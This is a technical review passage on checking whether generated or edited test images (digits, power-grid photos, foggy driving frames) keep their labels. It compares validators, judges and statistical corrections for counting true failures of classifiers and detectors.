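Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any of the models they tested. A judge that shares the tested model's weaknesses can reject real failures. Suppose a generator reports 100 failures, of which 40 images kept their label and 60 turned into the class that the classifier predicted. A judge that names the class correctly for 90% of images, and picks the original label in half of its errors on the 60 changed images, accepts 36 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. Real failures then make up 92% of the accepted images. If the judge instead misreads half of the 40 in the same way as the classifier,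 it accepts only 20 of them, along with the same 3 changed images. Real failures still make up 87% of the accepted images, but the judge has rejected half of the real failures, the ones caused by weaknesses that both models share.

A judge's agreement with humans can also depend on which model generated the images. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) compared two judges with human scores for generated images, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.85 with each other. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.835 on images from Nano Banana Pro, which is also in the Gemini family, but only 0.584 on images from FLUX.2-dev, an unrelated generator. The other judge, Qwen3-VL, reached 0.736 and 0.754 respectively. One judge and two generators are too few to establish that models favour images from their own family, but Gemini-3-Pro's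 overall κ of 0.706 would not have shown the gap.

Judges of similar size can differ widely on the same images. On 2,400 outputs that experts had labelled for object arrangement, *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) reports a κ of 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.72 for InternVL3-8B, 0.62 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.47 for a LLaVA variant.

The procedure around the judge can matter as much as the judge. On 117 questions about generated images, *GenOlympiad* (2026) found that a vision-language model gave the same answer as the majority of three people 68.4% of the time when asked directly, and 91.5% of the time when the procedure first tied the question to evidence in the image. Across all 365 questions in the human check, the full procedure agreed with people on 95.3% of pass or fail verdicts. Three different judges agreed with one another more than 96% of the time. The researchers take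 this as a sign of robustness, but the judges could also share the same mistakes, as human assessors can. Agreement between judges therefore can't replace a sample labelled by people, and for test images that sample should include some whose label has changed.

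## Edited camera scenes, where the label is a box, a mask or a steering angle

Engineers who test driving systems often take a daytime camera frame and edit it to show fog, dusk or another city. The original frame, called the seed, usually has a label more detailed than a class name. The label may be a box around each pedestrian, a mask that assigns every pixel to a class such as "road", the course of the lane markings, or the correct steering angle. An edit can make such a label wrong even if every object stays recognisable, for instance by moving a pedestrian slightly to the left.

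### How much change each label tolerates

An image preserves a class name when h(x) = y, which is an exact match. That is too strict for a box, because two careful people rarely draw the same one. A definition for detailed labels needs a distance d between labels and a tolerance τ:

d(h(x′), y) ≤ τ

Here x′ is the edited frame, y is the label copied from the seed, and h(x′) is the label that competent annotators would give x′ from scratch.

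| Label | What must stay the same | What may change | Reasonable tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | The number of objects, and the class, position and size of each | Colour, lighting, background | A shift that is small relative to the object |
| Mask | The class of each pixel | Texture and colour within a region | A few pixels along the borders |
| Lane | The number and course of the markings | Brightness, wear, road surface | A shift that is small relative to the width of the lane |
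| Steering angle | The shape of the road, the car's place on it and its grip | Scenery, sky, lighting | An error that would not take the car out of its lane |

Boxes are usually compared by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Tests of detectors commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. If an edit moves a pedestrian 4 pixels sideways and the pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, the old and new boxes have an IoU of 36/44, or 0.82. For a distant pedestrian whose box is 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 6/14, or 0.43, so the copied box is now wrong.

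The tolerance for the edit should be tighter than the detector's own, because the two errors can add up. Suppose the edit moves the wider pedestrian by 10 pixels, for an IoU of 0.60, and the detector places its box 4 pixels further in the same direction. The IoU with the old label is 26/54, or 0.48, so the test records an error, even though the detector's box has an IoU of 0.82 with the pedestrian's real position.

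IoU is a poor measure for thin labels. *FrozenDrive* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, measures lane alignment as the mean IoU between the true lanes and the lanes in the generated image. A sideways shift of 2 pixels lowers the IoU of a 4-pixel-wide marking to 0.33, though a driver would hardly notice the shift. Mean IoU can still rank two generators, but a tester who needs a cut-off would do better to measure the shift as a share of the lane's width.

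The tolerance for a steering angle depends on how the error would affect the car. A car with axles 2.7 metres apart and 0.85 metres of free lane on each side leaves the lane after about 16 metres if it holds its wheels one degree off the correct angle. An error in a single frame does far less harm, because the car steers again at the next one.

The image doesn't always determine the correct steering angle, either. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) left out snow and rain because a car with less grip may need a different angle on the same road. They kept 52 other conditions, which they assumed preserve the label. One of these is "winter", which may well lead the model to add snow to the image.

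### A pedestrian in fog

Suppose a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels shows one pedestrian in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a generator changes the scene from a clear day to fog. The table gives five possible results, assuming that the detector under test finds everything people can see and that a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5.

| What happens to the pedestrian | Does the old box still fit? | Output of an accurate detector | What the test records |
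|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes paler but stays visible | Yes | The pedestrian | Pass |
| Moves 20 pixels sideways | No, the IoU is 0.33 | The pedestrian in the new place | A missed pedestrian and a false alarm |
| Fades until nobody can see them | No | Nothing | A missed pedestrian |
| Disappears from the scene | No | Nothing | A missed pedestrian |
| Appears twice | Yes, but the copy has no box | Both pedestrians | A false alarm |

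In the last four rows, the test reports one or two errors that an accurate detector did not make. The duplicate pedestrian can also hide a real error. If the detector finds the original and misses the duplicate, its output matches the label and the test passes.

A pedestrian fades gradually in fog, so the tester has to decide when to remove the box. The tester could thicken the fog in steps, as *CNS-Bench* does with snow, and remove the box once people need a hint to recognise the pedestrian. If low fog hides only the legs, the visible half of the body fills half of the old box, so a detector that outlines only the visible part has an IoU of 0.5 with that box.

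An edit can also preserve one label and make another wrong. Removing a pedestrian from the pavement makes their box wrong but leaves the lane labels and steering angle correct. If the pedestrian was crossing the road, any braking label is wrong too.

### Thirteen similarity measures and a person for the doubtful pairs

A check that compares the edited image with its original has an advantage over a VAE because the original's label is known, so the check only needs to determine whether the relevant content survived. A single similarity measure, such as SSIM, may not suit every set of images, so Ghobari and colleagues combine thirteen in a tool called HiL-TV (human-in-the-loop test input validation). Nine compare pixels or their statistics, and four use the features or outputs of trained networks.

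HiL-TV works on pairs of an original and an edited image:

1. People label a first share of the pairs as valid or invalid.
2. The program calculates the thirteen measures for each pair and trains a small classifier on them. It doesn't use the images themselves, so retraining takes little time.
3. The classifier judges the remaining pairs. The program accepts every verdict whose confidence reaches a threshold α.
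4. From the pairs still undecided, the program draws a batch at random for a person to label. It then retrains the classifier and returns to step 3 until no pairs remain.

This procedure, in which people label the cases the model is uncertain about, is called *active learning*. The program retrains on both the human verdicts and its own accepted ones and never rechecks them, so a confident mistake in an early round becomes training data for later rounds.

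Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on the power-grid photographs from the opening section. SmartInside AI had edited 847 photographs with a diffusion model to show rain, fog and snow at three strengths each, producing 7,623 images. Two labellers from outside the research team rejected images that had lost key parts of the equipment, contained invented objects or looked badly blurred, discoloured or unnaturally lit. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.69. The researchers dropped the images on which the labellers disagreed, leaving 6,493.

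Company experts then checked that cracked insulators still looked cracked, and sound ones still looked sound, in the images that both labellers had passed. Of the pairs, 54.2% counted as valid. The experts checked label preservation, whereas the labellers' criteria mixed validity with realism. The published accuracy is for the combined verdict, so it does not show how often the program detects that a crack has vanished.

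The second image set contains 1,574 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from Hu and colleagues' study of how much corruption people tolerate. An edited image counts as valid if people gave it the same answer, "car" or "not car", as its original, and 80.7% were valid.

The table compares HiL-TV's best published trade-offs with a simple baseline, in which people label the same share of pairs, chosen at random, and accept the rest. The last column excludes the hand-labelled pairs, which count as correct in HiL-TV's accuracy.

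| Image set | Share labelled by hand | HiL-TV | Baseline | HiL-TV on the pairs it judged itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96.0% | 63% | 95.0% |
| Power grid | 43.0% | 99.0% | 74% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5% | 90.8% | 84% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96.0% | 90% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99.0% | 97% | 94.4% |

The gain over the baseline on the power-grid images is far larger than any automatic validator's gain on digits. To reach 96% accuracy, people labelled about 1,270 pairs and the program labelled the other 5,200. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker, because people had to label more than four fifths of the set to reach 99% accuracy.

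Both sets of figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers simulated the human answers from stored labels, so those answers were never wrong, and had already removed the power-grid pairs that people found hard to agree on. They also selected the best results from 720 configurations per image set, though this matters little for the power grid, where three of the four types of classifier exceeded 94% in every configuration.

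The measures are less informative on CIFAR-10 than on the power-grid images. There, the similarity of network features correlated with the human verdicts at 0.78 and visual information fidelity at 0.70, while VAE reconstruction error correlated at 0.02. On CIFAR-10, no correlation was stronger than 0.28, positive or negative. Ghobari and colleagues attribute the gap to resolution, since the power-grid images are much larger, at 512 by 320 pixels. The CIFAR-10 labels may also contribute, because whether someone gives the same answer after a fifth of a second depends on how clear the original was, which a measure of the difference between two images doesn't capture.

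Ghobari's 2024 master's thesis on the same tool, *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs*, reports how the classifiers did without active learning. The best one for the power grid used only three measures and reached 90.3%. The thesis uses a different version of the CIFAR-10 set, with 1,273 pairs, of which 16.4% were valid. The best classifiers on that set reached 84.1% to 85.8%, compared with 83.6% for rejecting every pair.

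In the later paper, a classifier using all the measures was on average 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a cut-off on visual information fidelity alone, and 15 points more accurate than a cut-off on VAE error. Active learning added another 7.5 points. Some of that gain may come from counting the pairs a person labeled as correct. If a classifier correctly judges 90% of unseen pairs and a person labels half of the set, 95% of the set is correct even if the classifier has not improved.

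Whole-image measures also work poorly for small labels. A 20-by-10-pixel crack takes up 0.12% of a power-grid image, and the pedestrian in the fog example takes up 0.43% of the frame. Fog changes nearly every pixel, so a measure that averages over the frame will hardly change if the pedestrian disappears.

### Comparing only the part that carries the label

A segmentation network assigns each pixel to a class, so a quality measure can use only the relevant parts of the image. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) compared 13 existing image-quality measures on translated driving images and found that they did not consistently track the behaviour of driving models. A segmentation measure adapted to the task tracked it better. This is evidence about the models' behaviour, not about whether people think the label survived.

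Baresi and colleagues use such a measure as a validator. Their driving models keep a car in its lane, so the relevant class is "road". A U-Net network marks the road in the original and the edited frame, and the OC-TSS (one-class targeted semantic segmentation) score measures how closely the two masks match, with 1 for a perfect match. They discard edited images that score below 0.9.

To choose that threshold, they sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and looked for a value at which two images would count as similar if they came from the same group and different if they didn't. If OC-TSS were a plain IoU, 0.9 would let a road 100 pixels wide shift sideways by 5 pixels. But three groups are a much coarser label than a steering angle, so this calibration can't show whether the check detects a slightly sharper bend.

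Baresi and colleagues then asked people whether the road had the same shape and direction in both images. They chose 108 pairs, half of which the validator had accepted, and counted only the 87 pairs on which at least two thirds of the assessors agreed.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports an error rate of 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. For a tester who uses only accepted images, the relevant rate is 3 of 51, or 6%, and with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The validator agreed with people on 78% of the pairs, compared with 74% if it had accepted every pair. Filtering raised the share of valid pairs from 74% to 94%, a larger improvement than either VAE check achieved on house numbers, but it also rejected 16 of the 64 valid pairs.

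Inpainting, one of the editing strategies, provides an independent check on the validator because it repaints everything except the road, which is protected by an exact mask from the simulator. The validator rejected fewer than 1% of these images, compared with 12% when another model then refined the whole picture and 48% when a model followed a written instruction. Since the road had not changed in the rejected inpainted images, either the new surroundings looked like more road or the U-Net failed to recognise the road that was still there.

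For city driving in the CARLA simulator, Baresi and colleagues extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, with a threshold of 0.9 for each. If the score again behaves like an IoU, this threshold is much stricter for small objects. A traffic light 10 pixels wide that moves sideways by one pixel would score 0.82 and fail. Comparing class masks can also fail to detect the loss of a whole person. If a nearby pedestrian covers 25,000 pixels and a distant one covers 600, the pedestrian mask still has an IoU of 0.98 after an edit removes the distant one. A check for boxes therefore has to match objects one by one.

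A mask also leaves out properties that matter for the correct action, such as the colour of a traffic light. In Baresi and colleagues' CARLA tests, the driving system ran 25 red lights in edited scenes and none in the originals. They protected the lights when they made the training images, but a faster network then redrew the scenes during the tests, and their human study did not cover CARLA. If the redrawing changed the colour of some lights, the system was responding correctly to the images it received.

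### Running a detector on the edited image

Some recent work does not check individual images. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) turned daytime frames from BDD100K, a collection of driving images with labelled boxes, into night frames for testing detectors. They used a model's internal features to measure three things: how close the artificial nights lie to real ones, how densely the images fill their region, and how much of the whole space they cover. All three measures describe a batch, so, like FID, they may hardly change if the edit erases a pedestrian from every tenth frame.

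A program can check each frame separately by running a trained detector on the edited image and matching the detected boxes to the expected ones by class and IoU. An unmatched expected box suggests that an object has moved, faded or disappeared, and an unmatched detected box suggests a duplicate or an invented object.

*The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) compares image-translation methods with a fixed detector, scored in two ways. For 600 snowy and rainy BDD100K frames, it scores the detector's output against the official boxes, with the score on the unedited frames as a baseline. For rendered scenes without usable boxes, it treats the detector's own confident boxes on the original images (962 in 100 images) as ground truth, and the score is the share of those objects that the detector still finds in the same place after translation.

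On the snowy and rainy frames, the paper's proposed method roughly halved the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score. CycleGAN-Turbo, the type of model that Hashemi and colleagues used, preserved it. This supports the assumption that objects stayed in place in Hashemi and colleagues' images, although their edits changed day to night, not the weather.

*AtteConDA* (2026) also treats predictions on the original image as the truth, and compares its segmentation, depth, edges and detected objects with those of the edited image. This needs no annotators, but it ignores any object that the detector missed in the original.

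The detector's confidence cut-off also affects the result. Suppose its confidence in a pedestrian drops from 0.80 in daylight to 0.45 in fog. With the cut-off of 0.5 from *The Domain Is a Residue*, the check would report the pedestrian as lost, even if people can see them. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 0.35, which would keep the pedestrian but lets in more false boxes. That paper draws new boxes on edited pictures of vehicles, copies the class from the original, and has people correct the boxes by eye. Images were removed for faults such as invented vehicles, distorted outlines, two vehicles merged into one, and missing parts such as a barrel. The images were for training, but these faults would affect tests too. New boxes solve the problem of shifted objects, but a copied class can still be wrong if the edit removed the part that identifies the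 vehicle.

### When the checker resembles the model under test

A detector-based check counts an object as gone if the detector cannot find it. If the detector shares the weaknesses of the model under test, the check rejects images that reveal real failures. The same is true of a vision-language judge.

Suppose a generator makes 1,100 foggy frames from seeds with one pedestrian each. People can still see the pedestrian in 1,000 frames, and the edit has removed the pedestrian from the other 100. The detector under test misses 100 of the 1,000 visible pedestrians, so its true miss rate is 10%. The table compares several checkers, none of which reports a pedestrian in the 100 empty frames. The two checkers in the last rows each miss 50 of the 1,000 visible pedestrians.

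| Checker | Frames accepted | Misses recorded | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 200 | 18.2% |
| Perfect | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| The model under test itself | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Another model, with 40 of its 50 misses on the same frames | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Another model, with independent misses | 950 | 95 | 10.0% |

The model under test looks perfect when it is used as its own checker. The last two checkers both accept 950 frames and agree with people on 1,050 of the 1,100, or 95%. A comparison with human verdicts on a random sample would therefore rate them equally, even though one of them hides 40% of the true failures.

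The same can happen with masks. If the U-Net and the lane-keeping model both struggle with, say, dust storms, the filter makes the test easier by rejecting valid dust-storm images. Baresi and colleagues regard rejecting valid images as the less serious error because it only takes extra time, which is right if the rejected images are no harder for the lane-keeping model than the others.

A checker with a different architecture helps only to the extent that it makes errors on different images from the detector under test. Two designs trained on the same frames may still fail on the same scenes, so different training data is probably as important. The detector in *The Domain Is a Residue* was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so it is a better candidate for checking a detector trained on driving scenes than another model trained on those scenes. A tester can also accept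 a frame if any one of several detectors finds the pedestrian. This loses fewer true failures but accepts more empty frames, because a false detection by any one detector is enough.

People can measure the overlap directly by looking at the frames that the checker rejected and on which the model under test failed. In the example, the checker with shared errors has 140 such frames, of which 40 still show a pedestrian, and the independent checker has 105, of which 5 do. If people look at 35 of the 140 and find a pedestrian in 10, the tester can estimate that the checker wrongly rejected 40 true failures. Adding these to the 60 recorded gives the correct total of 100.

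People can also supply the checker's training data, as they did for Maryam and colleagues' DeepNaqqal validator. For bounding boxes, though, they would have to judge each object in the frame rather than the image as a whole.

In simulated scenes, the exact position of every object is known before the edit, even that of a pedestrian hidden from the camera behind a wall. The boxes can still need filtering. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) proposes a filter for the boxes that CARLA supplies and reports that filtering made detectors trained on the boxes more accurate.

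When the pedestrian's exact position is known, a generator can leave those pixels unchanged, as inpainting did with the road. The box is then certain to stay correct, but a brightly lit person in front of a grey street is unrealistic, and the image no longer tests whether the detector can find a pedestrian in fog.

Using the simulator's distances is a better solution for fog. In the standard physical model, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−3d/V) of its contrast, where the visibility V is the distance at which 5% remains. With a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian keeps about 30% of their contrast at 20 metres, 9% at 40 metres and under 3% at 60 metres. A tester could use these distances to render the fog and delete the box of anyone beyond 50 metres before running a detector. The choice of which labels to keep then depends only on geometry, so errors that a checker shares with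 the model under test cannot affect it.

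## Whether a failure on an invalid image should count

A tester who filters images with any of these checks assumes that failures on invalid images are worthless, but many researchers do not filter. Guo and colleagues report that studies most often judge a generator by the number of error-revealing images it finds within a fixed budget. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) do this on a large scale in *FuzzInsight*. Their generator adds effects such as fog, brightness and motion blur to correctly classified pictures, and counts every resulting picture that the classifier gets wrong. It counted 1,539,109 failures on four image sets, 923,289 of them from the 7,400 usable seeds of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They set no limit on pixel change because such limits can rule out weather and lighting effects. In one of their examples, the classifier misclassifies a house number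 as a 5 although people can clearly see a 6. They include a validity assessment in their published data, but they report no validity rate for the 1.5 million failures in the article.

### The argument for discarding such failures

The case for leaving out failures on bad images has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test reveals a fault only if the tester knows the right answer for that input.
2. An invalid image has no right answer, and an image that has changed class has a different right answer from the expected label.
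3. Therefore, a mismatch with the expected label on such an image reveals no fault.

A tester can tell that a classifier's answer is wrong without knowing the right answer, and that is enough to count a fault. If people can't decide whether a digit is a 4 or a 9, there is no single right answer, but "7" is still wrong. A more accurate rule gives each image a set of acceptable answers and counts a fault when the classifier's answer is outside that set.

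| Image | Acceptable answers | Answers that reveal a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A clear 5, made from a 5 | 5 | Any other digit |
| A clear 6, made from a 5 | 6 | Any other digit, including 5 |
| A digit halfway between 4 and 9 | 4 or 9 | Any other digit |
| A black square, with no rule about unreadable images | Any | None |
| A black square, for a system that must reject unreadable images | "No digit" | Every digit |

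The last two rows show that the claim about invalid images depends on the specification. No answer a digit reader gives to a black square is wrong unless the specification says what the reader should do with one. If the specification requires a rejection, all of the classifier's usual outputs are wrong.

The reported mismatch is still not evidence of a fault, so a tester should discard the report. But if people can read the image, the tester should keep it with its new label, because the classifier may still be wrong about it.

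### Dirty lenses, attackers and odd failures

Cameras produce unreadable images when mud covers the lens, the sensor fails, or direct sunlight washes out the image. A car that confidently reports an empty road in these conditions is dangerous, which is a good reason to test systems on unreadable images. Such a test checks whether the system detects that the image is unreadable, and it does not depend on the expected label.

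Suppose people confirm that 200 generated images are unreadable, and the system should reject them all. It rejects 150, gives 40 a label other than the expected one, and gives 10 the expected label by luck, so it has failed 50 times. A generator that looks for wrong labels would count only 40 failures, or 190 if it also treated rejections as wrong. The tester also needs readable images, because a system that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

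Security testers point out that an attacker does not care whether an image is realistic, which is a good reason not to discard an image for looking odd. But the attacker still needs the system to give a wrong answer, so a security test usually has to keep label preservation. If someone adds faint speckle to a cheque and a machine reads a 1 as a 7, the machine has made an error. If they redraw the 1 as a 7, they have forged the cheque, but the machine has read it correctly. The exception is an attacker who wants a system to accept a meaningless image, such as a pattern that unlocks a phone, where the right answer is to reject the image.

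The strongest argument for keeping invalid images is that an odd failure can point to a real weakness. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Kroening and colleagues (2021) used generative models to make test images that vary in features such as shape, texture and colour. Their method found faults that existing methods missed, both ones they had deliberately put into networks and new ones in state-of-the-art networks. When a fault is deliberate, the tester knows the network is faulty without needing a label, so an unreadable image could be informative if the faulty network and the sound one treat it differently.

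In ordinary testing, nobody knows in advance whether there is a fault, so a failure on an invalid image is only a reason to investigate. If a classifier labels many speckled, unreadable images "8", a tester can add a little speckle to real digits, confirm that people can still read them, and check whether the classifier mislabels those as "8" too. Any errors on the readable digits count as failures. If there are none, the tester has learned how the network responds to noise but has no failure to report.

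Improvement after retraining does not show whether the original failures were true. When Vekariya and colleagues retrained their networks on generated images, average accuracy on other generated images rose from 2.82% to 80.36%, while accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. But they scored the generated images against the seeds' labels, so a network that learned to answer "5" for an unreadable blur made from a 5 would also score higher. The initial 2.82% is not evidence of a weakness either, because the generator had collected those images for being misclassified.

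### Why false failures pile up for good models

A small share of bad labels can account for most of the reported failures if the model rarely makes a mistake. Let b be the share of generated images whose expected label is wrong, either because the image is invalid or because it now shows another class. Let m be the share of those images on which the model's answer differs from the expected label, and e the model's error rate on the other images. By Bayes' rule, the share of reported failures that are false is

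b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·e)

If 2% of 100,000 generated images have a broken label and the model disagrees with the expected label on 90% of those, there will be 1,800 false failures, however good the model is. The number of true failures depends on e.

| True error rate | True failures | False failures | Share of failures that are false | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 1,800 | 16% | 11.6% |
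| 1% | 980 | 1,800 | 65% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,800 | 95% | 1.9% |

Between the last two rows, the model becomes ten times better, but its apparent error rate falls by only a third. To keep the share of false failures at about 65%, the tester would also have to cut the share of broken labels tenfold. Even a check that kept every true failure and removed 90% of the false ones would leave 180 false failures and 98 true ones.

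The formula treats b as fixed, which suits a generator that alters images at random. The problem is worse with a search, which keeps changing an image until the model's answer changes. The better the model, the further the search has to change the image, so b rises as e falls. In the larger of the two surveys described earlier, both assessors confirmed only 35% of the reported failures.

Selection of this kind also affects real photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every apparent mistake that a network with 3 billion parameters made on ImageNet photographs for which experts had already listed the acceptable labels. A panel of five reviewed the 676 mistakes and found that in 298 of them (44%), the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault. Correcting these cases lowered the model's error rate from 3.7%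 to 2.1%. The panel considered 40.7% of the remaining 378 mistakes obviously wrong. These are about 154 images, nearly a quarter of the apparent mistakes, and a tester would not want to lose them.

Part of the problem was that the experts had compiled the acceptable labels by reviewing the answers of earlier models. No earlier model had given 221 of the 676 answers for the same image, and the panel found that the model was right or the label wrong in 140 of those 221. A test can therefore count a correct answer as a mistake because no earlier model gave it.

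Wrong labels can also make the worse model rank higher. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in the QuickDraw sketch dataset. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But larger networks reproduced the systematic label errors more often, and on ImageNet a small network would outperform a larger one if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

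With generated images, counting these failures favors a model that ignores changes people can see. Suppose all 2,000 broken images in the example now clearly show a different digit. A model that classifies them as people do fails all 2,000 tests, while a model that still outputs the original digit passes. The second model could make 2,000 more errors than the first on the remaining images and still get the same score.

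### Evidence from two digit classifiers and two cars

DeepJanus gave an early sign that better models fail on images that are harder for people to read. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used this curve-editing generator to look for pairs of similar inputs where the model gets one right and the other wrong. They call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. They expected a poor digit classifier's frontier to contain clear digits, and a good classifier's frontier to contain digits that people also struggle to read.

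They trained two classifiers of the same design on the same MNIST images. One reached 99.11% accuracy, and the other, which they deliberately trained with a much lower learning rate, reached 84.34%. They ran DeepJanus on both, once for each digit, and selected 90 misclassified images per classifier. For each digit, they sorted the images by distance from a reference digit in a handwriting-like font, divided them into nine groups and drew one image from each, so that the sample would not consist only of slightly altered digits.

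Twenty Mechanical Turk workers, each with a different set of images, named the digits and rated their own confidence from −2 to 2.

| Classifier | Failures examined | People saw the seed's digit | People saw another digit | Mean confidence when they saw the seed's digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.11% accurate | 90 | 69 | 21 (23%) | 0.46 |
| 84.34% accurate | 90 | 82 | 8 (9%) | 1.52 |

The difference between 21 and 8 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). In a separate survey, pairs of workers saw one image from each classifier and chose the one that was easier to recognise. When the workers agreed, they chose the weaker classifier's image 95% of the time.

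Only one person judged each image in the main survey, so a careless answer could count as a lost label. If workers misread one clear digit in ten, that could explain all eight of the weaker classifier's lost labels, but not most of the gap between the classifiers. The workers also had to choose a digit, with no option for "not a digit", so the 21 images mix digits that had changed with images that showed nothing recognisable, although Riccio and Tonella call them all invalid. Even for the better classifier, 77% of the failures still showed the expected digit, so dismissing its failures as unreadable would have been wrong in most cases.

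In the second experiment, a network steered a simulated car along a lane. DeepJanus edited the shape of the road, and a failure meant that the car left its lane. Riccio and Tonella judged validity by American highway guidelines, which recommend a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. The better-trained network failed on 142 roads, one of which met the guideline, by less than half a foot. The network trained on a single type of road failed on 229, of which 56 (24%) met it.

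This gap is larger than the one for digits, but "invalid" means something different here. A road with a sharp bend still has a correct steering angle, and a person can see which way the road goes, so failures on such roads reveal real limits of the network. Leaving them out is justified if the system need not handle roads outside the guidelines, which is a decision about where the car will drive. If the car may meet an old mountain road with bends tighter than the guidelines allow, the failures count.

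### When a filter flatters the model

A validity check can also discard true failures. The survey by Riccio and Tonella implies that about 69 of the 75 DeepXplore MNIST digits that people judged valid were true failures. DAIV accepted only 10 of those 75, along with all 18 digits that people judged invalid. A tester who counted only the accepted images would report 28 failures, about 40% of the true number, and at most 10 of the 28 would be true.

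Counting a false failure wastes investigators' time. Dola and colleagues warn that developers may stop using generators if they have to look through too many invalid images, and these images also inflate neuron coverage. Discarding a true failure has no immediate effect because nobody sees it, but the weakness stays in the model. This is worst when the check shares the model's weaknesses, as in the foggy street scenes. Testers can use a check to decide which failures to look at first, but should also look at some of those it rejected.

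### Correcting the count from a sample

A tester can estimate how many failures are true without inspecting all of them. Suppose a generator reports 1,000 failures, and people examine 100 of them at random and find that 40 are true. The estimate is then 400 true failures, with a 95% interval of about 310 to 500.

Northcutt and colleagues did the same for the labels in QuickDraw. A program flagged 6,825,383 sketches as probably mislabelled. Mechanical Turk workers checked a random 2,500 of these and confirmed 1,870, or 74.8%, which implies about 5.1 million wrong labels (the 95% interval for random sampling is about 5.0 to 5.2 million). Northcutt and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the program may have missed some wrong labels.

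The equivalent for a test generator is an error among the tests that passed, such as a 5 that has become a 6 but that the classifier still labels a 5. Finding these errors requires checking a sample of the passing images. If people check 300 of 19,000 passing images and find no such error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, or 190 images.

An automated check can make the sample more informative. Suppose it accepts 700 of the 1,000 failures and rejects 300. People examine 100 from each group and find 90 true failures among the accepted images and 20 among the rejected ones. The estimated number of true failures is 0.9 × 700 + 0.2 × 300 = 690, with an interval of about 643 to 737. Judging a simple random sample of 200 images would give an interval about a third wider. The check also wrongly rejected an estimated 60 true failures.

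Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a more general method for combining a few human labels with many automatic ones. In its simplest form, the estimated share of true failures is

share true in the hand-checked sample + (share accepted in the whole batch − share accepted in the sample)

If 40% of the hand-checked images are true failures, and the check accepts 45% of that sample but 50% of the whole batch, the estimate is 40% plus the 5-point difference, or 45%. The check corrects only for an unlucky draw, so its mistakes cannot bias the estimate. The confidence intervals are valid however the check works, and they narrow as it agrees better with people. However, the sample has to be drawn at random from the batch.

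Some testers may want to measure a check's errors once and reuse them on later batches. They can use the formula given earlier for correcting an annotator's mistakes. It is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. On SVHN, DAIV accepted 74% of the valid images and 43% of the invalid ones. If it accepted 60% of a new batch, the estimated share of valid images would be

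(0.60 − 0.43) / (0.74 − 0.43) = 0.17 / 0.31 = 55%

That estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the 43% comes from only 70 invalid images and the true figure could be between about 32% and 54%. The estimate for the new batch would be 67% at the low end of that range and 30% at the high end. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. On MNIST, DAIV accepted 70% of the valid images and all of the invalid ones, so the denominator is negative and a higher acceptance rate would imply fewer valid images.

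Rare events are also hard to count this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on finding banned material online, shows that if 0.1% of items are violations and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items are not violations. Estimating such a small error rate takes many hand-checked negatives. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts rare events in police crash reports, therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by an earlier filter, 78% of which are real cases. A tester can similarly apply the correction to reported failures instead of all generated images.

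Reusing the check's error rates also assumes that they are the same for every batch. They differed between generators in the earlier comparisons, where DAIV rejected every redrawn house number from DeepJanus and none of Sinvad's. The rates may also change when a new model is under test, because the search will select different images. It is safer to have a person judge a fresh sample from each batch, which takes only a few minutes for 100 images if the task is as simple as reading digits.

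### What a safety argument can claim

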